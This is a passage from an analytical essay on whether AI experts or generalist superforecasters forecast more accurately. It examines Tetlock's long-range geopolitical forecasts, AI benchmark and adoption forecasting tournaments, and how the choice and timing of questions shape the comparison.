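For the four AI results, this effect is small and runs against expectation. Three of the questions asked for test scores on a fixed date, so they would have resolved even if progress had stopped. The fourth, on the Olympiad, was probably included because it settled early. Without it, the experts' average probability rises from 24.6% to 30.0% and the superforecasters' from 9.7% to 12.2%. The experts' average lead in Brier score also rises, from 0.235 to 0.274. The Olympiad question favoured the experts too, but by less, because both groups gave the result so little chance that they scored almost equally badly on it.

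The tournament's AGI question can resolve "yes" before its deadline. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will lead by about 0.15. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will lead by 0.008, but only once the deadline has passed. A scorecard published before then can include this question only if it has resolved "yes", which favours the experts.

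The two effects of early scoring therefore depend on how the organisers phrase the questions and when they score them. Fixed-date questions about rare events mostly reward low probabilities, while open-ended questions scored as they resolve reward forecasts of early dates. A question set with enough of both could lead experts and generalists to score equally, but that result would come from the organisers' choice of formats.

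### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

An older set of forecasts shows how the same comparison changes over longer time horizons. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders through secession, force or negotiation. After the last of these forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the set in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

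The groups were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven counted as nuclear specialists and nine as specialists on borders, with some overlap. Participants classified themselves, and in 1997 they did so by whether they had written on the subject. They spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers, which means that participants were themselves predicting no change most of the time.

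To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues used only subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, and they chose countries for which change was plausible. The nuclear list covered states with weapons programmes, states that had abandoned one, and others with the capacity to build a bomb. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions resolved as change. Only three countries changed in that time, so if the list had included all 200 or so countries, the share would have been about 1.5% and a forecast of no change would have looked almost perfect.

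The table gives the average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every country the true frequency of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and period | Share that changed | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
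| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When forecasting nuclear status over five years, the experts only matched the no-change forecast, and the non-experts did slightly worse. Over ten years, both groups easily beat it. On borders, where 10% of cases changed within five years, both groups beat the no-change forecast even over that shorter period. The share of cases that change within the period therefore seems to matter more than the number of years.

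The nuclear experts still led the non-experts at five years, but only by about 0.01, compared with 0.03 at ten and twenty-five years. Their knowledge already showed in their forecasts for Pakistan, the only country to change in the first five years, in 1998. The experts had on average given that change a 58% chance and the non-experts 38%. But it was one question in 42, so this large difference hardly affected the average.

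The nuclear specialists did better because they could distinguish the changes that would happen from those that wouldn't, not because they were generally bolder or more cautious. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened, compared with 52% from non-experts, and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. They gave 37% to the changes that happened over 25 years, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to those that didn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows better-understood principles than the break-up of a state does.

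Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists kept their lead when only the hard cases were counted, which suggests that it did not come merely from dismissing countries such as Sweden and Brazil, as any careful newspaper reader could have done. One definition of "hard" includes only the three countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers. The result under that definition is weak evidence, because choosing only countries that did so favours whoever gave higher probabilities. The results under the wider definitions are more convincing, because these add Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, none of which declared itself a nuclear power.

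There are still reasons for caution. Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions, and the statistical test treats each country at each of the three dates as a separate case, although the outcomes overlap heavily. The non-experts were educated people from other fields, and superforecasters might have done better. Tetlock and colleagues call their questions "a deliberately biased sample" of those they could have asked.

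### Which group expects less change

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next twenty-five, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, and the specialists had the better average Brier score over the two periods, 0.01 compared with 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 compared with 0.73.

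An uneventful period thus helped the experts on nuclear war. It would help the superforecasters on a question like the one about Bostrom and AGI, because they give lower probabilities on AI. Near-term questions about rare events favour whichever group gives the lower probabilities, as long as few of the events happen, and don't inherently favour generalists.

For AI, the general claim that near-term questions favour generalists goes beyond the evidence. The arithmetic is sound for rare events with fixed dates, and a forecast of no change was hard to beat on the tournament's first 38 questions. But we can only infer that this helped the superforecasters more than the experts. The inference is plausible for the climate technologies, where the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate. However, the experts did better on the AI tests, which were also near-term questions.

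Two other findings suggest that any such advantage was modest. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Where the two camps give similar probabilities, an uneventful outcome can't favour either by much. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. If generally expecting little change had greatly improved scores on the 38 questions, the most accurate participants would probably also have been the least worried about catastrophe.

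The tournament should eventually allow a more direct test, because the same people forecast hydrogen costs and carbon capture for both 2024 and 2030. If near dates favour superforecasters, the experts should do relatively better on the 2030 questions. Unusually fast or slow progress in either technology could produce the same pattern, so the test will need more than those two subjects.

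## Benchmark scores against real-world use

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions that looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no sign that the site's combined forecasts overestimated or underestimated progress across all 69 questions. But they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this.

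### How opposite errors cancel

Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could find the percentile at which the actual result fell. For example, a result was at the 30th percentile if the forecasters had given a 30% chance to that result or a lower one. When forecasts are unbiased and express the right amount of uncertainty, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions. If progress is consistently faster than forecast, they cluster near 100.

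Prieto used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual distribution of percentiles and a perfectly even one. The gap was smaller than the roughly 16 percentage points needed to rule out chance at the usual 5% level with 69 independent questions.

A pooled test of this kind can miss large errors. Suppose every benchmark result falls in the upper half of the forecasters' range, and the results for an equal number of questions on computing power all fall in the lower half. If the results are evenly spread within each half, the pooled percentiles will be evenly spread across the whole range, even though the forecasts were too low on every benchmark question and too high on every computing question.

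Prieto therefore also calculated a 95% interval for the average percentile of each type of question. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far off. More of those results fell below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas a well-calibrated forecaster would expect four times as many between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

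A group that expected somewhat more progress than this crowd on everything would probably have been more accurate than the crowd on benchmarks but less accurate on computing power and papers. Prieto scored a single combined forecast, so we don't know whether AI experts would have been such a group.

Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. Several concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers. These machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones lack the graphics processors that AI relies on. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

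None of the four types directly measured how many people or firms used AI, either. The tournament shows that forecasters can underestimate test scores while overestimating the resources and attention that go into a field, but it provides much less evidence about adoption.

Prieto found no relation between accuracy and the time until a question resolved, even after controlling for question type. So if a set of questions is unbalanced by type, choosing a different mix of resolution dates wouldn't fix the imbalance.

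### Two years of forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released the MATH test, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

In the first results, forecasters had underestimated progress on three of four benchmarks. They had predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH for 2022, far below the actual 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video-recognition test. But they overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

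The MATH result also depended on the timing of one release. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic.

At that point Steinhardt thought AI researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised by how high the Hypermind forecasts were, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year.

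By June 2023 the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts. He ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then the superforecasters from the same tournament, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt called this too low at the time because he estimated that combining two existing systems would already give about 74%.

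Steinhardt's ranking of the two tournament groups rests on an indirect measure. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, and 2024 hadn't arrived, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 to estimate the probability of a score above each group's 95th percentile. If a group's range is right, that probability should be about 5%. For superforecasters it was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and for experts it was 15% and 30%. Both groups looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the forecasts against the actual results and found the same order, but these were the same people's forecasts on the same tests, so this isn't a second experiment.

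Steinhardt offers two reasons why experts did better than he had expected. Experts who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and they may put more effort into formal predictions with some money at stake than into the hallway conversations on which he had based his earlier view.

There is also a simpler explanation for part of the experts' lead. Steinhardt suggests that they may have heard about Minerva's result in time for their forecasts. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached, though they raised their forecasts later. Knowing the latest results is an advantage of working in a field, but it is a different skill from predicting the field's progress, and the advantage disappears once everyone has read the announcement.

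### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A larger survey allows a comparison of benchmarks with other outcomes. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the online publication AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year, and 421 responded. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of them claimed professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

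The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result. Ideally it would be about 80%.

| Question | Latest value shown at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
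| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. On revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. (Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3% after publication, so the interval figure in that row may be based on the older result.) Respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty better on benchmarks than on real-world outcomes. Epoch AI suggests that this was partly because they had poorer data on real-world effects to extrapolate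 from.

Outside the benchmarks, respondents overestimated public concern about AI and greatly underestimated AI revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined revenue figure at the end of that year was about $6.4bn. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, their median would have been about $22bn, which would have removed about 40% of the error but still left a large one.

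The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. The exception is a large one because revenue was the survey's closest measure of use, and even this unusually bullish group underestimated it by almost half.

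Respondents who expected fast AI progress did not score better on the benchmark questions. Those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others (higher is better). This difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had led on AI tests because they expected more progress. By 2025 the typical respondent to this survey already expected a lot of it, so there was less to gain from expecting even more.

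The timing of a forecast mattered more. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. If one group in a study answers a week before such an announcement and the other a week after, the gap between them may reflect little more than when they answered.

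### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to comparing experts with superforecasters, because both groups answer the same questions about benchmarks and real-world outcomes. Many of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI systems have already surpassed some of them.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

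The error is large in percentage terms but amounts to only about three problems, because the set had just 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three different ones. A difference of three problems is weak evidence of how well someone understands AI's programming ability, but it would count as a full question in a comparison of experts and generalists.

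Murphy and colleagues report a median expert forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 50% from the public. The best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so both forecasts will probably be too low, and the public's by more.

A third benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its "80% time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of that year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes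 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

This question can barely distinguish experts from superforecasters, whatever the final figure, because their medians are six minutes apart. If both groups' uncertainty followed bell curves of the same width on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, their probabilities would differ by at most about 3 percentage points at any threshold. One group could still score better by giving a more suitable range, but a better central estimate would make little difference.

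Other questions on the panel separate the groups more, though not always in the expected direction.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Year when three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10bn | 2032 | 2033 |
| Share of new hires at large technology firms with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

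The superforecasters expect faster progress on the time horizon than the experts do. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If AI systems reach 8 hours before 2028, this will be a benchmark question on which the generalists did better by expecting more progress.

The hiring question reverses the usual pattern in another way. Inexperienced workers made up 7% of hires when the panel answered, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The experts forecast almost no change from that level, while the superforecasters expected a partial recovery. The difference between the two groups' forecasts of data-centre capacity is small enough that it could be due to chance.

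The two groups may also be converging. Both rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. The closer the groups' forecasts are, the more questions a comparison needs to show which group is more accurate.

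### Measuring how much people use AI

The panel's question about work hours shows why results on adoption are harder to score. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Participants saw a figure of 2% for November 2024 from an economics paper. A later version of that paper put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

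The same forecast implies ninefold growth from the first figure but about 4.4-fold growth from the second. An expert who made the forecast by multiplying today's level by about nine would have answered 37% if the survey had shown 4.1%. On a question like this, a low forecast may reflect a bad starting figure more than a belief in slow adoption.

The same uncertainty could affect how the question is resolved. The upper estimate for 2024 is about four times the lower one. Suppose generalists forecast 12% and experts 18%, and in 2030 the available methods give estimates from 8% to 32%. Which group was more accurate would then depend on the method used.

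The US Census Bureau's measure, the share of firms that use AI, is simpler to look up than the share of working hours AI assists with, but the two can differ widely. If every firm has ten employees, and one of them uses AI for a tenth of their working time, then 100% of firms use AI but it assists with only 1% of hours. Generalists who expect many firms to try AI without changing much could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, though both would count as adoption questions.

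Economic effects are also hard to attribute to AI because they have many causes. Some panellists thought AI would keep entry-level hiring low, while others pointed to the state of the economy. A recession could reduce hiring and make the first group's forecast look accurate even if AI had little effect. Benchmark forecasts have the same problem, since the outcome can depend on whether a company publishes a score, but the score at least measures an AI system's performance.

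### Would a different mix change the winner?

No published study appears to have properly tested whether question sets with many benchmark questions favour experts and those with many adoption questions favour generalists, as these results might suggest. A proper test would require scoring both groups on both types of question, ideally with the same people answering all the questions at the same time.

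| Study | Experts and generalists scored separately? | Benchmarks scored? | Real-world use scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI tournament | No | Yes | Economic indicators only |
| Steinhardt's comparison | Partly, by an indirect measure | Yes | No |
| 2022 tournament | Yes | Yes | No separate AI result published |
| AI Digest survey | No | Yes | Revenue |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Scores by type not yet published | Overtaken forecasts only | Not yet |

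Prieto notes that both leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts took part in an earlier series of Metaculus questions, 34 of which had resolved. But their scores, too, are reported only for the crowd as a whole, so the two groups can't be compared. This crowd did much better than the one in the later tournament, with an average log score of 1.77 compared with 0.70 on questions about quantities (higher is better). The two sets of questions were different, so the forecasters may have been better or the questions may have been easier.

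The evidence that benchmark questions favour experts comes almost entirely from the three language-model tests in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across that tournament as a whole. This doesn't show that questions about real-world use favour superforecasters, because any lead they had may have come from subjects other than AI.

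No scored forecasts yet support the second half of the claim, that adoption questions favour generalists, but there is an argument for it. When experts and superforecasters on the panel disagree, the experts usually expect more progress, so the superforecasters will tend to be closer if adoption is slower than both expect. This is plausible for questions about work hours, since firms may take years to reorganise around a new tool. But the argument fails whenever adoption outpaces both forecasts. If generalists had forecast $12bn for the AI companies' revenue and experts $18bn, the actual $30.4bn would have favoured the experts, as the benchmarks did in 2022.

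The type of question is therefore only a rough guide to which group will forecast more accurately. It was a fairly good guide for tests of language models from 2021 to 2023, because progress on them outran nearly everyone's expectations. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, which suggests that the type of question has become a less reliable guide. A benchmark-heavy set from that year would have favoured people who could judge how progress would differ between these tests, and it isn't obvious that they would all be AI experts.

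A better argument for expecting a difference is that each group may know things the other doesn't. Steinhardt used expert knowledge in his forecast for MATH, listing specific sources of improvement, such as better prompting and further training on mathematics, and estimating how many points each would add. He later judged that he had identified most of the right sources, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. No one has published a similar record for generalists forecasting adoption, so the idea that they know more about it is plausible but lacks similar evidence.

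### Which type should count for more

New benchmark scores appear within months and are easy to look up, and a study can include dozens of them. This lets researchers compare AI experts with generalists while the comparison is still useful. If researchers waited for reliable figures on work hours, they might not learn until 2032 which group's 2026 forecasts were more accurate.

Benchmark scores are more ambiguous than they look, though, and someone who forecasts them is partly forecasting what the test's owners and the AI companies will do. The rules for Steinhardt's MATH question disallowed some training data, which excluded a method that would have added about 10 points to the 2023 score. A version of GPT-4 that could run code soon reached 84.3%, and readers disagreed about whether that counted. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The survey's starting figure for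 o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's own testing gave 18.7%.

A benchmark question also stops distinguishing experts from generalists once both groups expect a score near the maximum. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that scores on leading tests often reach the maximum within two years of release. A long-running comparison would therefore need a steady supply of new tests, and the choice of those tests could also affect the results.

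The strongest objection is that high benchmark scores may not mean much outside the test. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. An accurate forecast of RE-Bench scores is therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate research. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording probably explain part of that 69-year gap, but many researchers evidently expect capability to arrive long before its economic effects. Even a perfect forecast of the first date would leave most of the disagreement about the second unresolved.

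Whether questions about benchmark scores or real-world use deserve more weight depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, but adjust workforce policy in response to observed labour-market effects. An agency worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has good reason to care who predicted Cybench scores accurately, because a few capable attackers could do harm long before most firms adopt the technology. A labour ministry would learn more from forecasts of hiring and work hours, even if it had to wait longer and accept rougher data.

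The labour ministry could judge forecasters by their accuracy on benchmarks if people who forecast benchmark scores well also forecast adoption well. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that they do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmark scores indicate real progress towards it. Two people with those views could make the same forecast for every benchmark, and so be equally accurate, while giving the ministry opposite advice about jobs.

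## Who writes the questions

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, commissioned the Metaculus tournament on AI and a separate list of AI questions, and helped pay for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many people in it work on risks from advanced AI. Many of the experts in these studies have ties to the movement. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

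Questions from the experts' circles might suit the experts better than the generalists. But a funder doesn't necessarily choose the questions, and questions from those circles aren't necessarily easier for experts to answer.

### How organisers get their questions

Anyone can propose a question on Metaculus. Volunteer moderators elected by the site's users publish the proposal or send it back with comments. In 2024 Metaculus listed its main focus areas as science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health, geopolitics and forecasts of ten or more years.

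Question authors on Metaculus have a good deal of influence. A question only has to interest some other users, so the topics depend on who uses the site. For a question about a quantity, authors also set the range of possible answers, which under the guidelines should be just wide enough that the result is very unlikely to fall outside it. They can quote predictions by public figures in the background text, which other forecasters read. But they can't decide the answer, because only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question.

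*AI safety forecasting questions*, the list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, reflects a more definite point of view. Its headings include the speed of AI progress, military uses, public opinion and ways effective altruists might get things wrong. It gives each question one to three stars for importance. It describes several three-star questions as suitable for a tournament, such as how much computing power the largest training run will use and what share of GDP will go to salaries. It marks other three-star questions as difficult or impossible to resolve, including the chance that a model much larger than GPT-4 will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Unless a tournament used the panel of judges that the list proposes for such cases, it would have many questions about computing power and few about loss of control.

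Other organisers start from scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, worked with Metaculus on questions about AI and nuclear weapons. IST first imagined worst cases and then asked which trends would have to converge to produce them, according to its *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024). In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology began with three scenarios for the AI industry and US–Chinese relations, as Axios reported in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). In one, tensions had eased as the industry grew. The choice of scenarios could affect a comparison, because if every question describes a step towards disaster and few of the steps happen, the less alarmed group will score better.

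The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel draws on a wider range of sources. Murphy and colleagues take ideas from academic papers, policy reports, prediction sites, the writings of leading figures in AI, their own past research, an academic advisory board and panellists' suggestions, then turn them into questions with fixed conditions. They list these sources for the panel as a whole, so readers usually can't tell who proposed a particular question. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors hold university posts, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. Murphy and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and an individual donor, Craig Falls, as funders.

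The experts supplied the options on two topics. In the first survey, participants described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. The organisers condensed the experts' answers into seven limitations, such as invented facts, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the next survey, they asked what percentage of the panel's experts would call each one a serious limitation by the end of 2030. They later did the same with barriers to adoption.

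The experts suggested the options, forecast how many experts would agree, and will cast the votes that resolve the question. Superforecasters must predict the opinions of a group they don't belong to. One vote among 339 changes the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, but the experts probably know better than the superforecasters what their colleagues think.

### What the panel asked about

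The panel's first three surveys contained 18 items, two of which collected only free-text answers. The organisers dropped the question about schools, and they won't resolve the one about AI's overall importance because the answer is subjective. That leaves 14 questions they can score.

The table sorts these questions by what their answers measure. Capability means what AI systems can do, adoption means how much people use them or what holds use back, and science means AI's part in research and discovery. Economy covers jobs, investment and electricity, and risk covers harm from AI. A question with several dates counts once under each year, and 1 January counts as the end of the previous year.

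| Type | Questions | Due 2025 | Due 2027 | Due 2030 | Due 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adoption | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Science | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Economy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 14 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4 |

The yearly figures are minimums, because the summary list of questions doesn't give every date. How the questions are sorted by type is partly a matter of judgement. One science question is whether AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and it could count as a capability question. The other two, on sales of AI-discovered drugs and on research papers that mention AI methods, could count as adoption questions. Reclassifying all three this way would give five questions on capability and nine on adoption or the economy. Only two of the 14 are about scores on standard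 tests, so the early panel isn't weighted towards benchmarks.

Seven of the questions ask for future values of figures that somebody had already published, such as official job counts or a poll on AI companionship. The people who collect data therefore help decide what forecasters can be asked. FrontierMath is the clearest case, since Epoch AI created the test, publishes the scores that will normally settle the question, and employs some of the panel's experts.

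The organisers say they usually study risk in separate projects, with participants who know each danger well, but they have since added questions about risk to the panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, and governments restricting the release of a model. Other surveys covered robotics, security and geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth survey around a long-standing concern of AI safety researchers, that AI systems that improve AI development could set off an explosion of capabilities. The mix of questions in the table therefore describes only the first three surveys.

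### Nick Bostrom as the judge of AGI

The 2022 tournament included a question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which plainly came from people familiar with work on AI risk. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI. People who work on those dangers know his views well, while a generalist who mostly forecasts elections and wars may have had to look him up.

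Naming a judge solves a practical problem. People disagree about what AGI is, but one person can give a clear answer. The drawback is that participants have to forecast Bostrom as well as AI. If we ignore the chance that he affirms AGI before it exists,

probability of "yes" = probability that AGI exists by the date × probability that Bostrom then says so

Suppose both groups give AGI a 10% chance. The experts are 90% sure that Bostrom would publicly say AGI had arrived if it had, while the generalists are only 30% sure, because he might hedge or say nothing. Their forecasts that he will say so would be 9% and 3%, which looks like a threefold disagreement about AI even though both groups think AGI is equally likely.

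For 2030, the experts' forecast was 9% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Doubts about whether Bostrom would speak up could explain the whole gap only if the superforecasters thought him nine times less likely to do so than the experts did, which is hard to believe. Most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about AI, but nobody can say exactly how much. The choice of judge must also have affected both forecasts, since a prominent sceptic would presumably have been slower than Bostrom to call anything AGI.

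By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its approach, asking whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A definition and a vote make the result depend much less on one person's habits. But the panel has 339 experts and only 60 superforecasters, so the experts will cast most of the votes unless the members of the public who answer its surveys also vote.

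### From 15% to 60% of labour

*AI safety forecasting questions* asks how long it will take to automate 60% of labour once AI has automated 15%. These thresholds come from a long-running debate in AI safety, which included Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement, about "take-off speed", or how quickly AI will go from fairly useful to transformative. The paper measures automation by how much less human time it would take to produce the same output as people did in 2023.

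The starting point is somewhat arbitrary. The list has another version that starts at 10% and asks what AI *could* automate. To see how much the starting point alone matters, suppose that automation follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that often describes the spread of a technology. The time it takes to go from a share p to a share q is then proportional to

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The increase in log-odds is 2.14 from 15% to 60%, and 2.60 from 10% to 60%. If the first step took five years, the second would take about 6.1 at the same rate. A forecaster who estimated about six years for take-off regardless of the starting point would be off by a year on the first version and almost exactly right on the second.

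A bigger difficulty is that the question can be resolved only if automation reaches 60%. Someone who expects it to stall at 20% can only give a very distant date, and would wait decades for any credit. The question would also resolve sooner if the take-off were fast. If AI passed 15% in 2032, organisers who checked in 2036 could resolve the question only if the take-off took four years or less.

The list gives this question three stars but expresses doubt that anyone could resolve it. No published comparison of experts and generalists appears to include it, or any of the list's 14 questions about the inputs to a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked at Open Philanthropy. Her model estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI. An economist could answer the question about GDP growth, but several others would mean little to someone who hadn't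 studied the model. The ratings suggest that the 14 questions weren't considered very important, since twelve have one star and two have two.

### How authorship could help one group

The simplest way a question can favor AI experts is by covering a topic they know. They may understand the question faster and already know the latest figure, even when the question sounds general. For instance, the panel's question about white-collar jobs uses six occupations to represent all such work, and software developers hold about 37% of the jobs in those six. The question is therefore largely about programmers, whose work AI experts know well.

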